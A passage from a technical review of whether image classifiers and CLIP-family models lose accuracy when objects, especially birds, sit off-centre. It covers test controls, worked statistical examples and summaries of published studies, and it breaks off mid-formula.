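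| Each side and each corner separately | One another | Uneven borders and differences between top and bottom |

The truncation control is hard to make because a bird whose tail is cut off by the frame, as in many real photographs, needs something to fill the place of the tail when it is moved to the centre. Filling it with background gives the bird an unnaturally straight end, which may cause the classifier to make errors and make truncation look more harmful than it is. One alternative is to cover the missing part with a plain bar, like a fence post. A second picture with the bar beside the whole bird then shows how much the bar itself affects the score.

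This control is still needed when comparing models with each other. Yung and colleagues, whose edge pictures include partly visible objects, guard against artefacts by comparing models instead of relying on absolute accuracies. But one model may do better at the edge only because it copes better with incomplete objects.

Object size needs close control because a small difference in size can look like an effect of position. When Fatima and colleagues placed 84-pixel objects on random backgrounds, the network ConvNeXt-Base recognised 50.8% in the centre and 46.5% in the top right corner. It recognised 67.4% of central objects at 112 pixels and 20.2% at 56 pixels. If accuracy changes steadily between these sizes, making a central object four to seven pixels smaller would lower accuracy as much as moving it to the corner.

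Testing the classifier on pictures without the bird shows which labels it associates with the background. If it labels an empty marsh "red-winged blackbird" and gives the same label to a wren at the edge of that marsh, the background probably determined the answer. But the background may have this effect only when the bird is off-centre, so background and position can't always be treated as separate causes. With 112-pixel objects on random backgrounds, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy was 6.5 points lower in the corner than in the centre. The drop was 28.4 points on backgrounds that Fatima and colleagues chose because they strongly suggested another class. The comparison is rough because the second set had only ten classes of object, nearly all of them dogs, but the background clearly can't be ignored.

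A flat-coloured background removes the scenery. Li found that, compared with plain grey, pictures of buildings behind aeroplanes lowered accuracy by 51 points and clouds lowered it by 4. If accuracy still differs between the centre and the edge of the frame against several flat colours, scenery cannot be the only cause.

For the pasting control, counting the birds whose results changed is better than comparing two totals. Li compared totals, so a classifier that began to misclassify 40 of the 800 objects after pasting, and began to recognise 40 others, would have seemed unaffected even though 80 of its results had changed.

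Testing for central selection requires four pictures of each pair of birds. In an invented example, a classifier recognises 80% of herons at the edge when the centre is empty and 60% when a mallard is in the centre, a drop of 20 points. When the heron is in the centre, accuracy falls by 5 points, from 86% with the heron alone to 81% with the mallard at the edge. The mallard is the same bird in both cases, so the extra 15 points are due to the arrangement. The two birds should be the same distance apart in both arrangements, because a closer mallard might interfere more.

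Scoring each side and corner separately can reveal faults that an average would understate. Wloka and Tsotsos combined their results only after finding no significant difference between left and right or between top and bottom. Another network may have different padding, so the same check is needed in each test.

### Dividing a gap between truncation and position

Suppose that the edge pictures in the invented example had cut off part of each bird. The tester adds the truncation control and gets:

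| Picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole bird in the centre | 86% |
| Cut bird in the centre | 82% |
| Cut bird at the edge | 80% |

The gap of 6 points then divides into

(86 − 82) + (82 − 80) = 4 points of truncation + 2 points of position.

Two-thirds of what looked like centre bias would have appeared wherever the bird was.

The remaining 2 points need their own paired counts. If the classifier got 70 cut birds right only in the centre and 50 only at the edge, McNemar's statistic would be 400/120 = 3.3, and the interval would run from about −0.1 to 4.1 points. A test with 1,000 birds can therefore leave little doubt that the whole gap is real, but still leave it uncertain whether position contributed to it.

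The division also depends on which step comes first. Suppose the tester can fit the whole bird inside the frame at the edge, and accuracy there is 85%. Moving a whole bird then lowers accuracy by 1 point and moving a cut bird lowers it by 2, while truncation lowers it by 4 points in the centre and 5 at the edge. Both divisions are valid, because each change has a slightly larger effect when the other is present. The whole-bird comparison is better for testing whether the classifier depends on position, because the whole bird is visible in both places.

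### From the pattern of results to a cause

The three hypotheses and the rival causes predict different patterns:

| Pattern of results | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| A cut bird does as badly in the centre as at the edge, and whole birds show no gap | Truncation |
| The gap disappears when central and edge birds are the same size | Size |
| The gap disappears on flat colours, and the wrong labels match those for the scene without the bird | Background |
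| The gap appears with pasted birds but not with a sliding window, and pasting a bird back changes its label | Paste artefacts |
| Whole birds of equal size show a gap even on flat colours, margins fall for most species, and errors go to look-alikes | Position-dependent sensitivity |
| Some species do worse in a place and others better, and errors go to the species that were common there in training | Position as class evidence |
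| The gap is small with an empty centre and large with another bird there, and swapping the two birds reverses the advantage | Central selection |
| There is no gap, and the interval excludes any gap large enough to matter | No important dependence on position for these birds at this size |

Real results will often match several rows. For example, a classifier that responds weakly to birds at the edge is more easily misled by the background when the bird is there, so a gap that shrinks on flat colours doesn't rule out position-dependent sensitivity. In that case, reporting the size of each effect is more informative than naming a single cause.

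### Why a drop does not show that position replaced the bird

It is tempting to conclude from a drop that the classifier was using the bird's position instead of its appearance. A simple model of the scores shows why that doesn't follow. Let the score for species k at position p be

s_k(p) = w(p) · a_k + g_k + c_k(p),

where a_k is the evidence from the bird's appearance, w(p) is how strongly the classifier responds to appearance at that position, g_k is the evidence from the background, and c_k(p) is the evidence from position itself.

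Suppose a chickadee's appearance gives "chickadee" a score of 3.0, and the background gives "junco" a score of 2.5. If w, the weight on the bird's appearance, falls from 1 to 0.8 at the edge, the score for "chickadee" drops to 2.4 and the label changes to "junco". In a second classifier, w stays at 1, so appearance still counts in full, but the edge position adds 0.6 to the score for "junco". That raises it to 3.1, and the label again changes to "junco". Only the second classifier treats position as evidence for a species.

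To measure reliance on a cue, a test has to make the cue suggest a wrong answer. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, did this with vision-language models. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. They then subtracted the models' error rate on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture:

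reliance = Pr(wrong when the cue misleads) − Pr(wrong in a matched control).

Any general damage from the editing should affect both questions and cancel out. Placebo edits, used as a further check on two models, changed the answers by only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

A bird test can use two groups that occupied different places in the training pictures. Suppose ducks were usually low in the frame and hawks high, and a tester gets these invented accuracies:

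| | Low in the frame | High in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks | 84% | 76% |
| Hawks | 81% | 85% |

Moving the birds up the frame lowers accuracy on ducks by 8 points and raises it on hawks by 4. A general weakness near the top would lower accuracy for both groups, and the average drop is (8 − 4)/2 = 2 points. Being in the other group's usual place lowers accuracy by (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points, which is the evidence that the classifier uses position to identify the class. The tester should repeat the comparison on flat-coloured backgrounds, because moving a duck up the frame also brings more water into view.

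Even with those 6 points, the classifier must be deciding most of its answers by the bird's appearance, because it is still right about 80% of the time when ducks and hawks are in the same place. If it used only position, it would give the same label to any bird in a given place, as Kayhan and van Gemert's network did when it scored 0.2% after the classes swapped places.

### Why a coarse test cannot clear a species test

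A classifier that recognises "bird" equally well everywhere in the frame may still confuse species at the edge. Mistaking a song sparrow for a Lincoln's sparrow counts as correct in the coarse test but as an error in the species test.

The size of the difference depends on the score margins. If moving to the edge lowers every bird's margin by the same amount δ, the centre-edge gap equals the share of birds whose margin in the centre was between 0 and δ. With a δ of 1, the coarse test has no gap if "bird" outscores "squirrel" by at least 4 in every image. The species test has a gap of 6 percentage points if the correct species outscores the nearest alternative by less than 1 for 60 of 1,000 birds.

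In a similar case, Li found that changing the background from plain grey altered accuracy for dogs by at most about 2 points, but Li counted an answer as right if it favoured dogs over the other seven kinds of object. A network could have mistaken a beagle for a basset on every background without losing accuracy.

Larger birds don't remove the problem either. Wloka and Tsotsos found that the drop near the border almost disappeared for their largest objects, but they were testing broad categories such as "bird" and "dog". They expect size to help less in tasks that depend on details within the object, such as telling sparrows apart. The part of the bird away from the border may be enough to identify it as a bird, while the streaks or bill shape that identify the species are close to the border.

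A tester can score the same pictures both by species and by broader group, such as sparrows or ducks, by adding up the probabilities of all the species in each group. If accuracy is lower for off-centre birds when scored by species but not by group, the classifier still recognises the kind of bird but is worse at telling apart species within a group.

### Are the shifted pictures merely unfamiliar?

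Networks do worse on pictures unlike those in their training set, so a drop may partly reflect unfamiliarity rather than position, which is a common objection to these tests. Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that the networks they tested had not trained on shrunken pictures inside a larger frame. Black surroundings, seams and inpainted patches are unfamiliar too. Testers can control for these artefacts by putting the same ones in the central pictures, or avoid them by sliding a window over real photographs.

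Even a sliding window leaves the bird in an unusual place, and the classifier may do worse there because it saw few such examples in training. That would still be dependence on position, provided the bird's place in the frame is the only unfamiliar thing about the picture. A translation-invariant classifier would give the same answer wherever the bird was, however rarely birds appeared there in training. But a drop isn't enough to show that the classifier learned to associate certain places with certain species, because a lack of training examples near the edge could cause one without any such association.

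Labels can also change when the picture is of a familiar kind. Shifman and Weiss's windows were ordinary crops of ImageNet photographs, much like those used to train networks, and one-pixel shifts still changed some labels. The baseline of small shifts near the centre is therefore useful here too, because it measures how unstable the classifier is even on familiar kinds of picture.

Training on the unusual positions can show whether the gap is avoidable. In Fatima and colleagues' tests with 84-pixel objects on their original backgrounds, ResNet-50's accuracy was 5.4 percentage points lower in the corner than in the centre. After further training on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of position, size and background, the difference was 0.8 points. This fits the idea that unfamiliarity caused much of the gap, but without the extra training, the network still does worse in the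 corner.

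## What tests on ImageNet-trained networks and detectors have found

In published tests, networks trained on ImageNet lost anywhere from zero to more than 65 percentage points of accuracy when an object moved from the centre of the frame to the edge. Most of the evidence comes from four studies published between 2020 and 2025. They relied heavily on networks that were already old, such as VGG-16 (2014) and ResNet-50 (2015), and the newest network in any of them dates from 2023. None of the studies gives separate results for telling bird species apart.

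### Objects that hang over the edge

In 2021, Yung and colleagues pasted 614 objects from 62 classes onto nature photographs that had no prominent subject. Each object covered 20% of the picture, and its centre moved through 441 positions, which produced 479,184 pictures. They compared vision transformers with ResNets of similar ImageNet accuracy, so that higher overall accuracy wouldn't be mistaken for robustness to position. The transformers kept much more of their best accuracy near the edges of the frame than the ResNets did. Yung and colleagues suggest that zero padding may explain the difference, because the ResNets use it in their convolutions and the transformers don't.

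Cropping, rather than position itself, may explain much of this advantage, because most of the positions cut off part of the object. A square object that covers 20% of the picture has sides √0.2 = 0.447 times the width of the frame, so it fits only if its centre is at least 0.224 frame widths from every edge. The positions were 0.05 apart, so only the 11 from 0.25 to 0.75 in each direction meet this condition. The whole object is therefore visible at 11 × 11 = 121 positions, or 27% of the total. At the outermost positions along each side, half the object is missing.

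The outermost of those 121 positions leave a gap of only 6 pixels between the object and the edge of a 224-pixel picture. But Yung and colleagues found the transformers only slightly more robust away from both the centre and the edges, and not at every position. The large difference therefore appears roughly where the objects are incomplete, and the transformers may simply be better at recognising incomplete objects.

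*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced the test pictures, reports similar results after removing objects that were less than 50% or 75% in view. That doesn't settle the matter, because for square objects the stricter filter removes every position whose centre is within a tenth of the frame's width of an edge, leaving almost nothing to compare there. The check also concerned a different finding, that networks become less sensitive to location with more training data.

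The same two papers found differences between ResNets that all use zero padding. A deeper network with layers three times as wide was less sensitive to location than ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 that rescales its feature maps using values from one picture at a time was also less sensitive than one that uses averages over many pictures. Padding alone therefore doesn't determine how much a network's performance drops at the edge.

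### Small objects near the border

In their 2020 test, Wloka and Tsotsos kept the whole object in view to avoid truncation. They tested the default version of Mask R-CNN from a standard software library. This network finds, outlines and labels the objects in a picture. They pasted their 284 objects into 34 scenes, in 3,980 combinations, and moved an 800-pixel window over each scene. They counted how often the network detected the object and how often it also gave the right label.

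| Longer side of the object | Drop in detections with any label | Drop in detections with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels (5% of the frame's width) | 10–15 points, reaching 75 pixels in from the border | 5–10 points, reaching equally far |
| 64 pixels (8%) | 7–10 points at the border, away from the corners | 7–10 points |
| 96 pixels (12%) | 2–3 points along the border, about 6 in the corners | Slightly larger |
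| 144 pixels (18%) | Less than 2 points, even in the corners | 3–5 points in the corners |

For the smallest objects, the weak region was a band 75 pixels wide along the edges of an 800-pixel frame, which is 34% of the frame's area. With 64-pixel objects, performance began to recover 15 to 20 pixels in from the border, though a drop of about 3 points remained across the wider band. The network lost fewer correct labels than detections for the smallest objects, presumably because it often mislabelled them in the centre too and so had fewer correct labels to lose.

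This is good evidence of position-dependent sensitivity. The object stayed fixed while the window moved, so neither truncation nor changing paste seams can explain the drop. The scenery in the frame did change, but that should mostly average out over thousands of combinations. The main limitation is that Wloka and Tsotsos tested a single network. They also give no error bars, and because they used each object about 14 times, the 3,980 combinations provide much less evidence than 3,980 independent ones would. The near-recovery at 144 pixels may not extend to identifying species, since any bird labelled "bird" counted as correct.

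Scoring only the detected objects can also be misleading. For objects of the smallest size, the network's outlines matched the true ones best in the corners and along part of the border. Wloka and Tsotsos suggest this is because the network detected only the objects that stood out most clearly there, which would also be the easiest to outline.

### Training without any objects near the edge

Szabó and Horváth examined the effect of the training pictures more directly, in a study first published in 2021 and revised in 2023. They placed handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs and trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to find and name the digits. They trained five networks on pictures with digits only in the central 30% of the frame's width and height, and five others on pictures with digits only outside the central 70%. No digit extended beyond the frame.

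| Digits in training | Loss on central digits | Loss on digits near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 0.00041 | 6.97 |
| Edge only | 0.00069 | 0.00042 |

For networks trained with digits in the centre, the loss was more than 16,000 times higher at the edge. This doesn't mean that they misread 16,000 times as many digits, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily and was almost zero in the centre. The results for networks trained only at the edge are more informative. Their loss was just 1.9 times as high in the centre as at the edge, so an unfamiliar position did little harm by itself and caused severe failure only when it was also close to the border.

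Replacing zero padding with wrap-around padding removed nearly all of this failure. Even networks trained on digits in only the central 10% of the frame's width and height had a loss of just 0.0017 in the outermost band, compared with 0.0006 in the centre. The tests used the same kinds of digits and training positions as before, so this is strong evidence that zero padding caused most of the failure.

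Collections of bird photos are rarely this extreme, since they usually include a few birds near the edge. When Szabó and Horváth allowed digits anywhere in the central 80% of the frame during training, only the outermost band remained a problem. When they allowed only the central 60%, the loss rose sharply much closer to the centre. The digits were also as bright as the image format allows, which makes the task far simpler than identifying a bird.

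### A drop of more than 65 points

The same study contains by far the largest published drop for ordinary photographs. Szabó and Horváth chose ten pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes. They shifted each picture by hand, sideways or vertically, until the object was at the boundary, and moved whatever left one edge to the opposite edge. They tested three networks with their usual weights, then retrained each in two ways. One version trained on pictures with random wrap-around shifts of up to a quarter of the frame. The other trained on ordinary pictures but used wrap-around padding.

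| Network and version | Ordinary ImageNet test pictures | 100 boundary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, usual weights | 70.8% | 7% |
| VGG-16, trained with shifts | 66.4% | 62% |
| VGG-16, wrap-around padding | 70.6% | 66% |
| ResNet-50, usual weights | 72.1% | 5% |
| ResNet-50, trained with shifts | 66.8% | 61% |
| ResNet-50, wrap-around padding | 71.8% | 65% |
| DenseNet-121, usual weights | 75.1% | 3% |
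| DenseNet-121, trained with shifts | 69.3% | 66% |
| DenseNet-121, wrap-around padding | 74.2% | 68% |

One of the pictures shows a junco, a small North American sparrow. VGG-16 gave "junco" a probability of 74% in the original picture. After the largest shift, it gave "junco" 0.7% and "ostrich" 99%. This is only one picture, and it doesn't show whether the network associated ostriches with that part of the frame.

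The small sample can't explain the drop by itself. If a network gets 5 of 100 pictures right, the 95% interval is about 2% to 11%. The comparison is still weak because the first column comes from the full ImageNet test set. Szabó and Horváth say the networks worked well on the 100 originals but don't report their accuracy, so the size of the drop on those pictures is unknown. They also give no rule for choosing the pictures.

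The seam left by wrapping is another possible cause. Szabó and Horváth reject it because small shifts also create a seam but changed the answers only slightly, and because confidence fell abruptly when the object approached the boundary. Their argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the seam lies close to the edge of the frame after a small shift and moves inwards as the shift grows.

Retraining shows that the shifted pictures still contain enough information to identify most of the objects. It doesn't show whether the original networks' errors came from the seam or the object's position, because both remedies prepare the network for seams as well as shifted objects. Training with shifts gives the network many pictures with seams. Wrap-around padding joins the opposite sides of every training picture, so the network learns to handle a seam at the border.

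Wrap-around padding appears to be the better remedy, since it lowers performance on ordinary pictures by less than 1 point, while training with shifts lowers it by 4 to 6 points. But this test favours wrap-around padding, because Szabó and Horváth moved the objects with nearly the same operation. A network with this padding treats pixels at the left and right edges as neighbours. A wrap-around shift leaves every pixel's neighbours unchanged, so for the network, the object is no closer to a border than before.

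With wrap-around padding, a filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour preserves a dot even at the edge of the image. In a row of five pixels, it turns 1 0 0 0 0 into 0 0 0 0 1, and 0 0 0 0 1 into 0 0 0 1 0. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 then use global average pooling, which gives the same result wherever the dot ends up, apart from aliasing, so their recovery was almost guaranteed. VGG-16's recovery to 66% is more impressive because it has fully connected layers, which provide no such guarantee.

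In a real photograph of an off-centre bird, by contrast, the scenery beyond the frame is missing, and wrap-around padding replaces it with pixels from the opposite side of the image. A fair test of this padding would slide a window over a wider photograph, as the digit experiment did.

Szabó and Horváth ran a similar test on Mask R-CNN with everyday scenes from MS-COCO, shifting each scene until a randomly chosen object touched the boundary. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The score for boxes fell from 33.6% to 15.6%. After retraining on shifted scenes, it was 31.7% on the originals and 28.4% on the shifted ones. However, a wrap-around shift can cut other objects in a scene in two, which probably explains part of the drop, and training on these divided objects probably explains part of the recovery.

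### A smaller drop from the same kind of shift

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the 65-point figure is unusual. The researchers tiled copies of each picture into a mosaic, moved the mosaic by up to 50 pixels in each direction and cut out a frame of the original size, which produces a wrap-around shift. They used 10,000 test pictures from 160 ImageNet classes and a VGG-16 whose feature maps fed directly into one new fully connected layer.

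Averaged over all the shifts, accuracy was 9 points lower than with no shift. The number of weights in the new layer implies an input 256 pixels wide, so the largest shift was about a fifth of the frame. ImageNet objects fill half the picture on average, and a centred square object of that size touches the edge after a shift of about 37 pixels. Larger shifts, including the largest one tested, make part of it reappear on the other side.

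The average includes many small shifts, and the drop was greater at the largest ones. Still, a seam and a moderate shift don't reduce every VGG-16 to 7%. The 100 boundary pictures may have had unusually small or difficult objects, the shifts may have been longer, or something else about the pictures may have been unusual. The published details aren't enough to tell which.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also replaced the fully connected layer with global average pooling followed by a much smaller layer. This reduced the average drop from 9 points to 6, and a version that pooled the maps at several depths reduced it to 5. So at most about half the drop came from separate weights for each position. They attribute some of the rest to aliasing, but objects that the shift split in two must also have contributed.

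### The same objects in the centre and in a corner

In 2025, Fatima and colleagues tested five networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 50 pictures per class for each combination of size, position and background. The table shows how many points of accuracy each network lost when an object moved from the centre to the top right corner of its own inpainted background. The last column covers only ten classes, nine dog breeds and one turtle.

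| Network | 56-pixel objects | 84-pixel objects | 112-pixel objects | 84-pixel objects, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 12.4 |
| CoAtNet | 5.0 | 16.4 | 0.2 | 22.8 |
| Hiera-Base | 15.1 | 12.6 | 4.8 | 20.0 |
| MViTv2-small | 10.1 | 16.3 | 5.7 | 24.8 |

ResNet-50 recognised 62.2% of 84-pixel objects in the centre and 56.8% in the corner. Object size had a much larger effect. In the centre, ResNet-50 recognised 72.4% of objects at 112 pixels and 45.8% at 56 pixels.

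On random backgrounds, the position effect disappeared for 84-pixel objects. ResNet-50 recognised 23.4% in the centre and 24.2% in the corner. But when Fatima and colleagues cut the objects out along their outlines instead of their boxes, its accuracy was 2.9 points lower in the corner. For 56-pixel objects on random backgrounds, its accuracy fell from 11.8% in the centre to 6.8% in the corner, a loss of over two-fifths of its correct answers. ConvNeXt-Base lost between 4 and 7 points on random backgrounds at every object size.

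The dog breeds come closest in these four studies to a test of similar species. With 84-pixel objects, all five networks lost more accuracy in the corner on the ten classes than on ImageNet as a whole. This would be expected if weak responses in the corner do most harm when the alternatives look alike. At 112 pixels the pattern disappeared, and CoAtNet even did better in the corner. Each accuracy for the ten classes comes from about 500 pictures, so the gaps could be off by several points. Fatima and colleagues also chose these classes because networks recognise them from the object and not the background, which could also explain the larger drops.

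The results also suggest that transformers are not generally better than convolutional networks at handling off-centre objects. Hiera and MViTv2, transformers that combine their patches in stages, are both more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but they lost two to three times as much accuracy as it did when 84-pixel objects were in the corner. A plainer transformer, pretrained as part of a CLIP model and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, lost 4.8 points, about the same as ResNet-50.

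### What retraining and augmentation changed

Networks with the same design can give very different results if they are trained differently. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation with one trained with random distortions, erased patches and blends of two pictures. The augmented version was more accurate on ordinary pictures (80.3% against 76.1%) but depended more on position.

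| ResNet-50 with 84-pixel objects | Centre | Corner | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, own background | 56.5% | 52.5% | 4.0 |
| Augmentation, own background | 65.7% | 58.5% | 7.3 |
| No augmentation, random background | 28.4% | 27.4% | 1.1 |
| Augmentation, random background | 33.3% | 20.0% | 13.3 |

Fatima and colleagues suggest that such augmentation does not account for misleading backgrounds and may emphasise them. A higher score on a standard benchmark does not guarantee a smaller centre-edge gap. A result for "ResNet-50" applies only to the particular set of weights tested.

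Fine-tuning on pictures like those in the test worked much better. After ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on equal numbers of every combination, its drop in accuracy with objects on their own backgrounds shrank from 9.1 points to 1.5 at 56 pixels and from 2.2 to 0.1 at 112 pixels. On random backgrounds, its accuracy with 56-pixel objects rose from 11.8% to 54.6% in the centre and from 6.8% to 54.5% in the corner.

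A small share of difficult pictures in training was enough to raise accuracy on them. In another version, only 40 of the 400 training pictures in each class showed small or medium objects on random backgrounds, and average accuracy on such pictures rose from 16.5% to 57.6%.

These gains are partly due to practice with pasted objects. Accuracy also rose, from 62.2% to 73.4%, on 84-pixel objects in the centre of their own backgrounds, where position was not the problem. Fatima and colleagues used the top right corner for both training and testing, so they did not test whether the network would do equally well in the bottom left or halfway along a side.

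### Tests with bird photographs

The closest thing to a position test on bird species is a 2025 study by Alshami and colleagues, which tested networks on CUB-200-2011. They replaced the usual centre crop with a crop around one of four off-centre points, chosen at random. The accuracy of a ConvNeXt-tiny network fell from 87.9% with centre crops to 77.0% with off-centre crops.

That 10.9-point drop reflects both the birds' off-centre position and the loss of parts of their bodies. Alshami and colleagues warn that a shifted crop may keep a bird's legs but cut off its body. They didn't test partly cropped birds in the centre, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each cause.

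Alshami and colleagues ran the test mainly to check their own method, AIM, in which the network learns to ignore parts of its feature maps. They conclude that AIM doesn't exploit centre bias, since it still focused on the visible parts of the birds and did better than the ordinary network. But the AIM versions lost about 9 points of accuracy, nearly as much as the ordinary network did. Either both networks depend on position to a similar degree, or both suffered mainly because parts of the birds were missing.

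*$A^2$* compares classifiers' accuracy on Waterbirds photographs grouped by how far the bird already was from the centre. The classifiers only had to tell land birds from water birds. iFAM, a network that learns which parts of a picture to use, was right on 98.6% of the 580 most central birds and 98.4% of the 580 least central. The paper's own method, which crops the picture around whatever a small transformer attends to, scored 92.2% and 93.1% respectively. Neither result suggests much dependence on position, but the off-centre birds may have been easier in other ways.

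The paper nevertheless concludes that iFAM relies on centre bias. iFAM's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 100% for the 58 most central birds to 81.8% for the 58 least central. This is weak evidence because that combination had fewer than 20 birds. The figures also conflict, since 81.8% requires at least two mistakes, but the paper's overall accuracy of 98.3% for the 58 least central birds means iFAM made only one.

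*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained recognition, lists pictures of off-centre birds among those that many methods get wrong. It describes difficult pictures but does not make a controlled comparison. No published test seems to have moved whole birds of a fixed size around the frame and measured how well a classifier identifies the species in CUB-200-2011, NABirds or iNaturalist.

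### Why the estimates differ

The tests changed different things along with position, and they measured different tasks:

| Test | Width of the object | How the object reached the edge | Test pictures per condition | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatima and colleagues, ResNet-50, random background | 38% of the frame | Pasted into a corner | 50,000 | None |
| Wloka and Tsotsos, Mask R-CNN, right labels | 5–18% | Window moved over a wider scene | 3,980 | About 3–10 |
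| Fatima and colleagues, ResNet-50, own background | 38% | Pasted into a corner | 50,000 | 5.4 |
| Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, VGG-16 | Not fixed | Wrap-around shift of any length up to 50 pixels | 10,000 | 9 on average |
| Alshami and colleagues, ConvNeXt-tiny | Not fixed, often cut off | Off-centre crop | About 5,800 | 10.9 |
| Szabó and Horváth, three classifiers | Not fixed | Wrap-around shift to the boundary | 100 | 64–72 |

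The way Szabó and Horváth built and chose their pictures probably explains most of their extreme result. Other studies tested three of the same kinds of network and found smaller drops for each. ResNet-50 lost 67 points in Szabó and Horváth's test but no more than about 15 in any of the tests by Fatima and colleagues. VGG-16 lost 64 points, against an average of 9 for Alabau-Bosque and colleagues. Mask R-CNN lost 18 points of average precision, whereas Wloka and Tsotsos found drops of 15 points or less in its detection rate, even with tiny objects. These comparisons are not exact, because the studies used different trained weights and different measures. The test needs repeating on a larger sample, with accuracy on the unshifted originals also reported, before the 65-point figure can serve as an estimate for ordinary photographs.

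Object size explains much of the variation among the smaller estimates. Wloka and Tsotsos found that the drop was steadily smaller for larger objects, and Szabó and Horváth found no loss of confidence for objects that filled more than a quarter of the picture. All five networks that Fatima and colleagues tested also lost less with objects at 112 pixels than at 56. A large object extends well beyond the region that the border affects.

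An object's size in pixels matters as well as its share of the frame. The largest objects in Wloka and Tsotsos's test took up 18% of the frame's width and were 144 pixels long, and scores for them fell by 3 to 5 points in the corners. Fatima and colleagues' smallest objects took up 25% of the width but were only 56 pixels long, so they had much less detail, and scores fell by 5 to 15 points. Detail also matters more for telling apart ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which look alike, than for a detector that only has to distinguish categories such as "bird" and "dog".

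The background can hide or enlarge a position effect. If a random background already makes the network misclassify most centred objects, as it did with ResNet-50 at 84 pixels, the few that the network still recognises may be distinctive enough to recognise anywhere. In other cases, the network's response to a centred object is just strong enough to outweigh a misleading background, and a slightly weaker response in the corner changes the answer. The effect depends on the network as well as the picture, as ResNet-50 with and without augmentation shows.

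The dog-breed results are probably the best available guide for a whole bird about a third as wide as the frame. They suggest a drop of roughly 8 to 25 points when the bird is in a corner, for networks without special training. At half the width of the frame, results for the same ten breeds ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 5. Because the tests used dogs and the pictures had pasting and inpainting faults, these figures are a starting point for choosing a sample size, not predictions for any particular classifier.

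## What tests on CLIP and multimodal models have found

Unlike ImageNet classifiers, CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture's embedding would be close to that of its own caption. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each possible answer and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) used captions of the form "a photo of a song sparrow bird" for 3,651 species.

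In many versions of CLIP, the image embedding comes only from the class token, which collects information from the patches. The model discards the patches after the last layer, so if the class token has picked up little about a bird at the edge, the label can't reflect what the patches there contained.

### Two objects in one photograph

Chew and colleagues tested 17 CLIP-family models on 418 photographs of a small object, such as a pot or a toy dog, with a table, chair or armchair. The object was on the furniture in the central photographs, and to the left or right of it or underneath it in the off-centre ones. The model chose between four captions naming the object, the furniture, both, or something else, and only the caption naming both counted as correct.

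| Model | Off-centre | Central | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.7% | 94.2% | 17.5 |
| SigLIP, 512-pixel input | 69.6% | 97.1% | 27.5 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.9% | 62.9% | 31.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 87.6% | 41.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 10.5% | 65.7% | 55.2 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 33.5% | 89.5% | 56.0 |

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and EVA02 and SigLIP are later related models. "B" and "L" stand for base and large models, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. All 17 models did worse on the off-centre photographs, by 17.5 to 56 points.

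Random guessing among four captions would be right 25% of the time, so OpenCLIP ViT-B/32's 10.5% accuracy means that it systematically chose a wrong caption. In the published example, that caption named only the chair in the middle. The test is mainly evidence of central selection, because every photograph contained a second object and one of the captions always named only that object. But a weaker response to the off-centre object could produce the same error. The furniture's size may also have contributed, since it was usually the larger object and no matching photographs showed the furniture at the edge and the small object in the middle.

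Objects under furniture also complicate the result, since they may be in shadow or partly behind a leg. Their average distance from the centre was 19% of the picture's diagonal, compared with 26–27% for objects at the sides and 6% for those on top. When Chew and colleagues left out the "under" photographs for four models, the gaps changed by only 1 to 4 points, so these photographs don't explain the main result. Something besides distance also affects accuracy. If a third of the off-centre photographs showed the object underneath, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was right on about 69% of those and 80% of those with the object at the side, even though the objects at the side were further from the centre.

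### One object of fixed size

In their second test, Chew and colleagues removed the competing object. They placed each of 3,000 small pictures of animals, vehicles, clothes and food on a textured background, once in the middle of a seven-by-seven grid and once at a random place in the outer ring. The table compares the results for the smallest objects with the gaps from the furniture photographs.

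| Model | Single object, centre | Single object, outer ring | Gap | Gap with furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19.1% | 15.7% | 3.4 | 31.0 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 17.2% | 15.1% | 2.1 | 55.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 35.2% | 31.4% | 3.8 | 41.6 |

The gaps are far smaller without a second object. The model with the largest gap in the furniture test has the smallest gap in the single-object test, and vice versa, so the two tests probably measure different faults. The single-object test is better evidence of sensitivity to position, because the size of the object and the kind of background stayed the same.

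The gaps look larger when compared with chance accuracy, which was 10% because each source collection supplied ten classes. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 9.1 points above chance with objects in the centre and 5.7 points above chance with objects in the outer ring, losing more than a third of its advantage. Larger objects raised accuracy but did not remove the gap.

### Where the off-centre object is lost

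To find out what the embedding contains, Chew and colleagues used SpLiCE, a method that rebuilds a picture's embedding from the embeddings of single words. It chooses the weights w that minimise

‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no weight below zero,

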